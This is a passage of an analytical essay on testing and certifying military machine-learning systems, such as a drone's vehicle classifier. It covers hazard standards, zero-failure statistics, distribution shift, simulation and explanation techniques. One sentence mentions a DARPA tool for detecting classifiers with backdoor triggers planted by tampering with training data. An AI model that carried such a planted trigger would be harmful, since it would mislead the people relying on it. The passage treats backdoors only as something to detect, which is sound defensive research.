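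Engineers usually repair a classifier by retraining it, which changes many weights at once. Suppose they retrain a classifier that mislabels school buses, and the number of test pictures it labels correctly rises from 9,700 to 9,720 out of 10,000. The retraining may have corrected 120 mistakes and introduced 100 new ones. If some of the new mistakes involve ambulances, the repair for school buses has made another hazard worse. The engineers therefore have to recheck every hazard that depends on the classifier after each repair.

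New versions of a learned component also undermine its approval. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of a 2023 National Academies report, explains that the US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases. Developmental testing checks whether the aircraft meets its technical specification, and operational testing checks whether typical users can carry out the mission in realistic conditions. The chapter concludes that processes built on this division fail for AI, whose developers train, evaluate and retrain in a continuous loop. It also says that models in service are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data.

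Some machine-learning models learn during use, but the drone's developers froze its weights. Assaad and Dorsey's description of machine-learning models as "inherently dynamic" can therefore mislead. Conditions on the road still change, such as when snow falls or the enemy switches to civilian lorries. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. If the army keeps the approved version, the test results become a worse guide to performance on the road, but if it retrains the classifier, the results apply to a model it no longer uses.

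The National Academies recommend a new operational test, possibly in a simulation, before any substantive update to an AI capability that performs a safety-critical mission. They expect most later versions to need shorter tests, depending on how much has changed. Shorter tests work well if engineers can tell what a change affects. They may not know this for a retrained classifier, because adding two hundred pictures of buses could change how it labels ambulances. The National Academies also expect that units with poor connections will have to retrain and retest models in the field. Two brigades could then fly the same drone with different classifiers.

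### Too much analysis for a trigger, too little for an adviser

If the classifier fires a weapon and nothing can stop a wrong shot in time, MIL-STD-882E requires its highest level of rigor, which includes analysis of the design and code. Nagy and colleagues conclude that it would probably be impossible to complete all of this work for a learned function.

They drew their conclusion from what the standard requires at that level, not from a failed attempt to certify a real weapon. One question they list is what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has limited understanding of the network. To develop new methods, they designed a fictional system in which two robots carry hazardous packages through a town and a neural network identifies the recipient by side profile. Delivering a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. They had no difficulty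 rating the hazards, because the index does not depend on whether a function uses AI. When the paper appeared, they had finished analysing the design of the AI functions but were still building them.

Their main advice is to give the AI less control. This makes the weapon safer and can move the index from 1 to 2, where the standard no longer requires code analysis. But index 2 still requires a design analysis, and it remains unclear what that means for a neural network. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) later presented fourteen tasks specifically for AI.

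The standard lets a programme seek acceptance of a High risk instead of paying for missing index 1 work. With ordinary software, the programme can usually pay for the analysis. If no method exists for analysing the classifier, the programme can only redesign the weapon or seek acceptance. The official deciding whether to accept the risk would also learn little from the rating, because a carefully tested classifier and a carelessly tested one would both be rated High.

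A classifier that only advises the commander has the opposite problem. On the more lenient reading of the standard, it gets index 3 because a human makes the decision. This is reasonable if the human is likely to notice a wrong label. Suppose the classifier mislabels 30 of every 1,000 vehicles. A commander with clear video and recent patrol reports might miss 3 of these mistakes, while one with only the label might miss 27. The lenient reading gives the software the same index in both cases.

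Nagy and colleagues read the standard more strictly. They hold that software providing safety-critical information must be rated index 2 or stricter if its failure could lead to a Catastrophic hazard. The adviser would then need a design analysis too, which engineers may not know how to do. The lenient reading avoids this analysis but relies on a human check that may be weak.

A review of a weapon's compliance with the laws of war can similarly miss problems with how the military uses it if the assessor examines only the software. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generated targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed a formal legal review. They think the problem lay mainly in how the military used the systems, including the speed and volume of the targeting data.

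### Calls for new approaches, 2021 to 2026

Official bodies had noticed many of these difficulties years earlier. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* (2021), the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence found traditional test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) insufficient and called for "an entirely new type of TEVV". It reasoned that AI systems are open to attack and often brittle at the edges of their competence, which are hard to predict. Another reason was that agencies had no common measures of whether these systems would work as intended, including alongside people and other systems. The commission wanted continuous testing, new test ranges and a different way of writing requirements.

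The 2023 National Academies report quotes the commission as calling the old testing "inefficient", but the phrase in the commission's own summary is "not sufficient", which is a more serious criticism. The Academies reached a more moderate conclusion, that the basic principles of systems engineering apply equally to AI but several critical parts of testing need a new approach. Their reasons included AI's dependence on data, its probabilistic behaviour, its continual updates, the difficulty of explaining its outputs and the risk of attacks on the model. They also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the committee that the office's proven test designs were insufficient for AI and that it did not yet have equivalents for AI.

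Some of this is now out of date. The US Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. The Academies also expected the successor to MIL-STD-882E to include an "AI criticality index" for setting the level of rigor, but the Air Force was still using MIL-STD-882E in May 2026.

In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) argue that the use of AI in decisions to go to war requires new approaches. They define safety as freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes, so an unnecessary war counts as a safety failure.

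A hypothetical decision-support system advises a leader who is considering the use of force. One group of models searches sensor data for departures from peacetime patterns, such as missile launches. Another looks for unusual items in intelligence reports, news and transcripts. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to further models that suggest strategies. Some of the data on the adversary's movements come from peacetime and were labelled for civilian purposes. The leader can ignore the system and also has human advisers.

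Assaad and Williams describe three kinds of complexity in such a system:

- **Interactive and nonlinear complexity** arises because the parts affect one another. An error can spread, and its effects may be hard to trace back to the cause. Peacetime data might lead the models to misjudge where enemy forces will go, and the leader might then use force unnecessarily.
- **Software complexity** comes from the learned models, whose outputs are probabilistic and hard to explain. If the system produces a surprising warning, the leader may not be able to tell whether it is an error or a correct report of an unusual event.
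- **Dynamic complexity** comes from speed and scale. Regulation falls behind the technology, and data arrive with different delays, so one recommendation may combine information from several different moments.

Of these problems, only software complexity depends on people being unable to understand how a model works. The drone's slow map combined information from different moments, and an engineer could fix that without understanding the classifier. A better argument for new approaches is that it may be impossible to test the imagined system realistically until a leader has acted on its advice in a real crisis.

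Assaad and Williams also claim that an AI system's unpredictability stays within the bounds of the machine's purpose and capabilities. This is partly right. The drone's classifier can only produce three labels and their scores, and it cannot steer the aircraft, so engineers can list the possible wrong outputs and work out what each could cause. But one of the three labels is "military truck", and applying it wrongly could get a farmer killed. The bounds also depend on what the machine is connected to, whatever its makers intended. If the army connects the classifier to a weapon, the same unpredictable label can fire it.

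Assaad and Williams's call for new approaches in their 2026 article seems to conflict with the 2025 note in which Assaad and Hepworth wrote that existing processes minimise the need for new ones. Assaad need not have changed position between the two, as the 2026 article cites nothing later than 2024 and may have been drafted first. The practical advice is also similar. Assaad and Williams recommend expert safety reviews, repeated at set points in the lifecycle, and clear roles and training for the people involved. They want these reviews to consider security, trust and liability as well. Most of this would fit into Assaad and Hepworth's lifecycle. The main addition is a possible independent regulator, for which Assaad and Williams suggest looking at how states control nuclear technology.

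The two works are harder to reconcile on evidence. Assaad and Hepworth expect a project team to show during development that the system complies with the law and that its operators' training works. If nobody can realistically test the war-advice system before a crisis, the team cannot fully do this. The process could still lead to a sound decision, because Assaad and Williams allow a safety review to end in a refusal to proceed. Established processes may therefore be enough to reject an untestable system, even though they provide no way to test it.

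### Ordinary software is hard to check too

A defender of the established processes can reply that ordinary software never fully met these assumptions. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Written requirements also have gaps. The drone's map could meet its specification and still show a military truck where a farmer was driving, because nobody had specified how quickly it must refresh. Suppliers also update ordinary programs for years after approval. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence acknowledged that software and humans have limits to their competence too, but complained that there is less science about why, when and how AI systems fail.

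The reply is convincing about exhaustive testing and largely convincing about incomplete requirements and changing versions, because engineers have long experience of managing all three. The reply is much weaker about reading the code. An engineer who cannot test every pair of numbers can still read the line that adds them and know what it will do with any pair, including those whose sum is too large for the computer to store. A program with millions of lines may be too much for one person to understand, but a team can divide it up so that each member understands a part. Dividing up the classifier's weights would not give a team the same understanding, because each engineer would have only a list of numbers.

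Some of these problems arise because the component is learned, and others because it is opaque. Suppose training had produced a short, readable rule that a vehicle is a military truck if it is longer than 6.3 metres and stands on a dirt track. An engineer would immediately see that the dirt track condition was a mistake and could remove it without changing the length condition. Three tests would cover the rule. But the army would still have no complete definition of a military truck, and the rule could still become outdated when the enemy changed vehicles. Making the classifier readable would help with tracing, coverage and repair, but much less with the missing specification or distribution shift.

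The New Lines Institute (2026) doubts that machine learning can meet the standards for safety-critical uses on its own, and recommends research on hybrid AI. It favours neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. With this approach, engineers could read the drone's rule about length and canvas covers, but a neural network might still have to decide whether the grey patch in the picture was canvas.

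## How much can testing show about a system nobody can inspect?

Even if engineers cannot predict from its weights what a drone's vehicle classifier will do, they can run it on pictures and count its mistakes. The count covers only the pictures they tried, so its value depends on how far the result applies to other pictures.

### What inspection adds to a test

Test pilots fly a new aircraft near its limits rather than at every combination of speed, height and load. Engineers who know aerodynamics then infer that it is safe between the tested points and unsafe beyond them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that testers can make such inferences only if they know what causes a system's behaviour, and that the less they know, the more trials they need.

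A pressure mine goes off when something heavy enough presses on it. Anyone who knows this can infer, without testing, that it will go off under a farmer as well as a soldier. A sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close serves a similar purpose, but if nobody knows how it picks its targets, testers have to check case by case whether it distinguishes farmers from soldiers.

Engineers can also draw the wrong conclusion from good results. Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that learns to drive on roads edged by kerbs or banks. The car may learn to find the edge of the road by looking for rising ground. It would then pass every test on such roads but drive off a cliff, where the ground falls away. More tests on roads with kerbs would make the engineers more confident without revealing the fault.

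Ordinary test plans rely on testers varying the factors that matter. Suppose the army tests the drone's classifier at four heights and three times of day, and it does well in all twelve combinations. If its labels depend on whether the road is dirt or tarmac, the testers have varied the wrong factors, and no statistical margin of error will show this. For the same reason, Porter and colleagues treat unexpectedly good performance as a warning, since it means the testers have misunderstood the system.

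They want testers to understand how a system makes decisions before measuring its performance, and to have legal rights to its decision software. Suppliers' trade secrets had already prevented testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems worked. A better contract could solve that problem, but it would not make a neural network's weights understandable.

Valid generalisation is sometimes possible without a model of the causes, although Porter and colleagues write that it never is. A polling company can estimate how a country will vote from a few thousand interviews without knowing why anyone votes the way they do, provided it picks people at random from the country's voters. Testers can treat an opaque classifier the same way if they can draw their test images at random from the images the drone will see in use.

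### Three thousand pictures without a mistake

Suppose the classifier gets a share p of all pictures wrong. It then has a probability of 1 − p of getting a randomly chosen picture right, and a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n independently chosen pictures right. The testers try n pictures and see no mistake. They can't conclude that p is zero, but they can work out how large p could be before such a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is where

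(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The testers can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this limit. For large n the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) solve the same equation for the number of trials needed to test software that judges whether shoppers are old enough to buy age-restricted goods.

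To support a claim of fewer than one mistake in 1,000 pictures, the testers need about 3,000 pictures without a mistake, or about 4,700 if the system makes one mistake. For a claim of fewer than one in a million, they need about 3 million without a mistake. A fleet of drones that labelled 10,000 vehicles a day could meet the one-in-1,000 target and still make nearly ten mistakes daily.

The limit applies only to the average over all pictures. If the army wants the same assurance in each of twenty conditions, such as five kinds of weather over four kinds of terrain, it needs 3,000 pictures without an error in each condition, or 60,000 in all. The 95% confidence then applies to each condition separately. To be 95% confident that all twenty limits hold at once, the army needs about 6,000 such pictures per condition, or 120,000 in all, by a standard cautious method.

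According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard model behind such estimates assumes that failures occur independently and with a constant probability. A camera that films one parked truck for two minutes at 25 frames a second produces 3,000 pictures, but they are closer to one independent trial than to 3,000. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used a new European military test set of 3,316 frames from only 80 videos. With no mistakes on this set, a model's failure rate would have an upper limit of 0.09% if each frame counted as a separate trial, but 3.7% if each video did.

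Civilian researchers also have few test images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a test set for driving in fog with 101 real images. A system that made no errors on them could still have an error rate of up to about 2.9% in similar conditions, at 95% confidence.

### Cases unlike the tests

Random sampling works only if the drone goes on meeting the kind of pictures the testers sampled. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add a term for distribution shift. Let q be the share of cases in service that fall outside the conditions the tests covered. Testers have no results for these cases, so the cautious assumption is that the classifier gets all of them wrong:

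worst-case failure rate = (1 − q)p + q

If p is 0.001 and q is 5%, the worst-case error rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 5.1%. That is about fifty times the rate the testers established, and nearly all of it comes from q. If they tested ten times as many familiar pictures and brought p down to 0.0001, the worst case would still be 5.0%. To promise less than one mistake in 1,000 overall, the army would have to show that q is also below one in 1,000.

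Kläs and colleagues apply the formula to a car that has to recognise German stop signs, with a target failure rate of 0.2%. The car may cross into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. The engineers use records of where the cars have driven and how often signs have changed to estimate q at 0.05%, which leaves about 0.15% for failures on familiar signs. The figures are illustrative. Kläs and colleagues warn that q usually cannot be calculated from statistics alone, so experts have to estimate it, and should do so pessimistically.

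A test set that covers the right conditions in the wrong proportions is easier to correct. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a way to re-weight test results by how often each kind of case should occur in use. Suppose the classifier gets 0.1% of pictures wrong in clear weather and 4% in snow. If a tenth of the test pictures show snow, its overall failure rate in testing is 0.49%, but in a winter when half the pictures show snow, it will be about 2.05%. Engineers can calculate this in advance because they have results for snow, but they can't do the same for a condition they never tested.

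War makes q larger and harder to estimate than it is on civilian roads, because an enemy will deliberately exploit the system's mistakes. If it learns that the drone overlooks lorries loaded with hay, it will put hay on all its lorries. Within a week, the share of military lorries unlike the test pictures could go from almost none to almost all, and no record of past traffic would have predicted this. The enemy has even more ways to change how a vehicle appears on radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that a vehicle's radar signature changes with its configuration, materials and camouflage, and that even a small change of viewing angle can alter which parts reflect most strongly.

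Developers also have few pictures of combat, and none of a war that has not started. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that military datasets are often small and sensitive because they show rare events and restricted equipment, and that public sources offer little variety.

### What happened when researchers changed the conditions

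One recent measurement comes fairly close to the pessimistic assumption that a classifier gets every unfamiliar case wrong. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those scenes, but 22.8% of the time on images from a factory, a town and woodland. If 5% of a drone's cases came from new scenes and it did this badly on them, its overall failure rate would be about 4.0%, compared with 5.1% if it got all of them wrong.

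Shaya then looked for the cause by blanking out parts of the images. A network given only the background still identified the vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% in the new ones. A network given only the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, better than one given the whole image. The background had misled the network, much as the dirt track might mislead the drone's classifier. A network can have the same fault and still score almost perfectly. On MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for over 25 years, Shaya's network scored 99.1% with the whole image and 73.3% with the vehicle removed.

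Shaya's tests with different viewing angles can help engineers decide how many angles the training images must cover. Accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, 39% when the gap was 30 degrees, and 26% when it was 45. In another experiment, the training images showed 30 vehicle types at the test angle and ten types only at other angles. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised those ten types 9.0% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30. A network trained on images of an army's own vehicles from every angle, but of enemy vehicles from only a few, could therefore label enemy vehicles as friendly. Shaya suggests passing an image to a human analyst whenever the gap is large. Engineers can do this without understanding the network, but only for changes they know about and can measure. *ATRNet-STAR*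 (2025), which introduced the 40-vehicle dataset, reports no good method for dealing with changes of scene and angle.

Moving to a new location hurts some models much more than others. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of image-recognition models to find replica landmines in pictures from Italy and tested them on pictures from the United States. They scored each model from 0 to 1, with missed mines and false alarms both lowering the score. All 35 did worse on the American pictures. The best model in Italy fell from 0.908 to 0.470, while the most robust fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. An army that chose the model with the best Italian score would have passed over one that did far better in the United States. Even the most robust model missed about a third of the mines in the American pictures.

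Mistakes by the testers can exaggerate such a fall. In the original version of the landmine dataset, the codes for the two types of mine were swapped in the American labels. Correcting them raised the average American score of one family of models by about 25 percentage points, although the models' answers had not changed.

Extra training can make an image model much more accurate on clear pictures but only slightly more accurate in snow. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested a general image model on 18 types of military vehicle. Training its final layer on a few pictures of each type raised accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. The researchers also covered the pictures with increasing amounts of artificial snow. After training, the model's robustness score, which is its average accuracy across all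 snow levels divided by its accuracy on clear pictures, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before training and 32% after, so the score fell because accuracy improved much more on clear pictures than in snow.

Engineers may also misjudge which conditions matter. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of models for self-driving cars, reports that fog lowered one model's score by 0.15%, while the largest drop in the study, 57.5%, occurred at night.

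Of these experiments, the one by Liezenga and colleagues came closest to military use, though none tested a weapon in service. They took models trained on civilian pictures and tested them on the European frames, which showed people, tanks and other vehicles in snow, in rain and partly behind trees. The best model scored 29.3% on a measure similar to the one for landmines. On small objects seen from the air, no model reached 10% on a stricter measure that requires accurate outlines. Part of the shortfall is harmless, because some models found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box they drew. The models had no military training, so the results are a reason to train on military pictures but do not show how well a purpose-built system would work.

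### Simulated radars and artificial pictures

Engineers who don't have enough real pictures can make artificial ones. In *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems*, Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues (2025) propose testing military AI on a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the system and its surroundings. They start with thousands of simulated trials under normal conditions, then make the conditions worse. Finally, they use generative AI to produce extreme situations that human testers might not think of.

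Engineers tried this on a simulated airborne radar in which a neural network finds moving vehicles. Quadrupling the strength of unwanted echoes from the ground greatly worsened the network's performance, so they enlarged the antenna from 50 elements to 200. Simulation let them find and reduce a weakness without understanding the network or flying an aircraft. The generative step produced realistic ground echoes in under 4 milliseconds, compared with 900 for the ordinary simulator, but that doesn't show it can find a disaster nobody expected.

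Engineers can run many more trials in simulation. Five thousand simulated trials without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.06%, but only for the simulated world. To apply that limit to a real road, the engineers must also show that the simulator contains everything that affects the network's output, and with an opaque network they do not know what that is. If the classifier relies on the texture of dirt, a simulator with realistic trucks but crude dirt could give very misleading results.

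A simulator can also miss how the people on board will react. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. When engineers put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off because of the same unusual manoeuvres that had impressed people in simulation.

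Artificial pictures are better suited to finding out which conditions cause problems. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers can change one thing, such as the light or the background, and keep everything else the same. For example, they could place the same simulated truck on dirt and then on tarmac. If the label changed, they would know that it depended on the surface. This recovers a little of what inspection would have shown, but only if somebody thinks to vary the surface. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that conclusions from artificial tests are only as good as the simulation. They also doubt that engineers can ever fully close the gap between artificial and real pictures, because some real variation is impossible to anticipate.

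In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) propose combining simulations, laboratory tests and field trials into one body of evidence and recording how realistic each one was. One of the researchers works in the Pentagon's operational test office. The proposal is sensible because a few real trials could show how far to trust thousands of simulated ones. But engineers would have to know how differences in realism affect a system's performance, and Seif and colleagues say that the methods for combining the evidence still need development. They add that much of the evidence belongs to the developers and never reaches the government.

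### Attacking the system, stopping early and watching it in service

Testers can also play the enemy and search for ways to fool the classifier. An afternoon with planks and a tarpaulin may reveal a weakness that thousands of ordinary pictures missed. If the testers find nothing, the result is harder to interpret. They did not choose their attempts at random, so the 3/n formula does not apply, and a real enemy may be more inventive or have more time. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an adversary can find a new trick and how quickly the army can counter it. Countering tricks quickly is a more realistic goal than building a classifier that nobody can fool, but the army has to notice a trick before it can respond.

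Sequential testing lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) proves that such a procedure can remove unsafe options after a limited number of trials. A classifier that gets 5% of pictures wrong will probably make several mistakes in the first hundred, so testers can reject it then. The method barely shortens the test for a good classifier, because showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 pictures classified without error. It also assumes that the failure rate stays fixed during the test, so testers must start counting again whenever engineers retrain the classifier. Shanahan, the retired general, expects updates within hours or days in wartime and suggests that trained testers in combat units may have to check them.

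Monitoring a system after fielding has the great advantage of using real cases. Porter and colleagues compare it to the training of young doctors. The army would first field the least risky function under supervision, and the system would record what it would have done if allowed to do more. The drone could label vehicles for months without anyone acting on the labels, while its records showed how well it performed in winter, on new roads and against enemy camouflage. Cases unlike any tested before would become part of the evidence, which reduces q in a way that more trials on the old pictures cannot.

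But somebody has to check what each vehicle really was. If patrols can check one label in ten, the drone must label 30,000 vehicles before the army has 3,000 checked results. Patrols will also check more vehicles on safe roads than near the front, so the sample will leave out many of the cases that matter most. If the enemy changes its lorries every few weeks, the first results may be out of date before the last ones arrive.

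## Can explanation techniques show engineers what the model is doing?

Testers would be less likely to vary the wrong factors if a technique could show them what the classifier's labels depended on.

Suppose the drone's vehicle classifier labels too many civilian lorries in snow as military trucks. In the training pictures, the military trucks had crossed open fields and left deep tracks, while the civilian lorries stood on cleared roads. The engineers want to know whether the label depends on the tracks.

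### Heat maps and feature scores

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it affects a trained model's output. In the simplest version, the computer calculates a slope for each pixel, which is how quickly the "military truck" score would change if only that pixel changed. If a toy model's score is 3 times the brightness of a track pixel plus 1 times the brightness of a cargo-bed pixel, the slopes are 3 and 1, so the track pixel shows up three times as strongly on the map as the cargo-bed pixel.

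If the map of a mislabelled lorry highlights the tracks rather than the lorry, the engineers can paint out the tracks and run the classifier again. If the label changes to "civilian truck", they have good evidence, independent of the map, that the tracks mattered in this picture. They can then retrain the classifier on pictures of lorries with tracks and army trucks without them, or avoid using it in snow.

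A map that is bright over the lorry is less informative, because it doesn't show how the network uses that part of the picture. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a husky, where the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The drone's map could likewise highlight the same cargo bed for "military truck" and for "civilian truck".

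Feature scores put a number on each part of the input. A common one, the Shapley value, comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are regions of the picture. Engineers blank out regions in every combination, record the model's score each time, and average what each region adds. With only two regions, the calculation is

vehicle's contribution = ½ × [(vehicle alone − nothing) + (whole picture − background alone)]

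Suppose the "military truck" score is 0 with everything blanked out, 2 with only the vehicle visible, 1 with only the background visible and 4 with both. Adding the vehicle raises the score by 2 when the background is blanked out and by 3 when it is visible, so the vehicle's average contribution is 2.5. The background's is 1.5, which is about 38% of the total.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background each contributed to the outputs of eight networks trained on MSTAR, an old set of radar images of military vehicles. The networks identified 93% to 98% of the test images correctly, but the background supplied between 27% and 50% of the measured contribution. The network with the best test result, 98.2%, depended most on the background. In another network, the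 vehicle itself lowered the score for the right answer for four of the ten vehicle types. Ordinary testing did not reveal this reliance on the background because each vehicle type had a similar background in the training and test images.

Li and colleagues then evened out the background's brightness relative to the vehicle. The background's contribution fell, so brightness was part of the cause, but the larger networks still relied on the background's texture. Other researchers have tried to fix the fault by retraining. A new training method in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment for Clutter Robust SAR Target* (2023) cut the background's contribution by an average of 25 percentage points, to below 10% in every network. *IRASNet* (2024) also used feature scores to check that a redesigned network relied less on the background.

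Engineers should still confirm such a repair on images from new places, because the scores depend on how they are calculated. For one type of network, MVGGNet, Li and colleagues put the background's contribution at 34%. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) puts it at 56%, using two regions instead of three and a different experimental set-up, and describes the measure as a rough estimate. Scores can also differ depending on whether a blanked-out region is filled with black pixels or random noise.

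### Heat maps of a network with random weights

A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one of two tests, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change a great deal. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

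The second test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Some of the heat maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. An engineer who sees the outline of a truck on a heat map may therefore be looking at little more than a tracing of the picture.

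Researchers dispute how severe these tests should be. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the results. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The paper still accepts that maps that don't depend on a model shouldn't be used to debug it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to models that locate objects as well as name them, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the randomisation test to check a new design.

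The army could reasonably require a supplier to run these tests on any heat maps it offers as evidence, and failure would be a good reason to reject a method for this purpose. But the tests show only whether the map depends on the weights, so a method that highlighted a different wrong patch for each set of weights would still pass.

### Models that engineers can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining black boxes and build readable models. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may use different information than the model does. Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again.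 Journalists approximated it with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Rudin compares it with a learned model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
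- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two were similarly accurate. The training program found the rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the predictions.

A model like this would suit the sealed road sensor if the army added measurements of length, weight and axle spacing. An engineer could read every rule and see that none mentioned tracks. The drone's model takes pixels as input, and a short rule about individual pixels would be useless. Rudin recommends prototype networks for pictures. During training, such a network selects parts of the pictures as typical of each label, for example the head of one species of bird. It classifies a new picture by how closely its parts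 resemble these prototypes, so the comparisons an engineer sees are the ones that produced the label.

In the drone's classifier, the engineers might find that one prototype for "military truck" was a patch of snow with tracks, and remove it. This is an advantage over a heat map, because the list of prototypes applies to every picture. But the network also learns its own measure of resemblance, which is much harder to read than the last step, where it uses the matches to choose a label. A prototype may show a cargo bed while the match depends on the snow lying on it, and the engineers would again have to paint things out of pictures to find this out.

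### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

In 2016, the Pentagon agency DARPA called for research on explainable AI and included a chart that showed more accurate kinds of model as harder to explain. Gunning and Aha also describe a tension between accuracy and explainability in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Rudin objects that the chart has no units and was not based on data. Turek, the programme's manager, labels a later version "notional" in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, which concedes part of Rudin's point.

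Rudin has good evidence that readable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. The team improved the predictions far more by interpreting the results and using them to correct the data. Rudin also argues that limited data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough set of them will probably include a readable one. This is a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find one.

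The case that readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes is weaker for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains there, and reports that prototype networks are harder to train than the black boxes they are based on and about as accurate. Whether readability reduces accuracy depends partly on whether a prototype network counts as readable.

Comparing models on pictures of familiar places also favours the wrong ones. The most accurate of the eight radar networks relied most on the background, which would probably make it less accurate in a new place. An army should compare a readable and an opaque classifier on pictures from places that are not in either one's training data. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box be required to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This requirement would be easy to add to a contract, and it would force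 the supplier to try a readable model.

DARPA's programme funded work on building readable models, changing deep networks so that their features were easier to explain, and fitting a simpler model to a black box's behaviour. One product, Guided Zoom, compares the evidence behind a label with the evidence the network used in training, and can correct the label. Turek reports that it raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on similar-looking types of aircraft, and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds. So explanation techniques can improve accuracy, though the network stays opaque.

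Another tool helped people find classifiers in which an attacker had planted a hidden trigger by tampering with the training. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred systems that explained their decisions, but this preference is not evidence that the explanations were true.

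The programme also studied software agents trained by trial and error. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation.

### Tracing the computation inside a network

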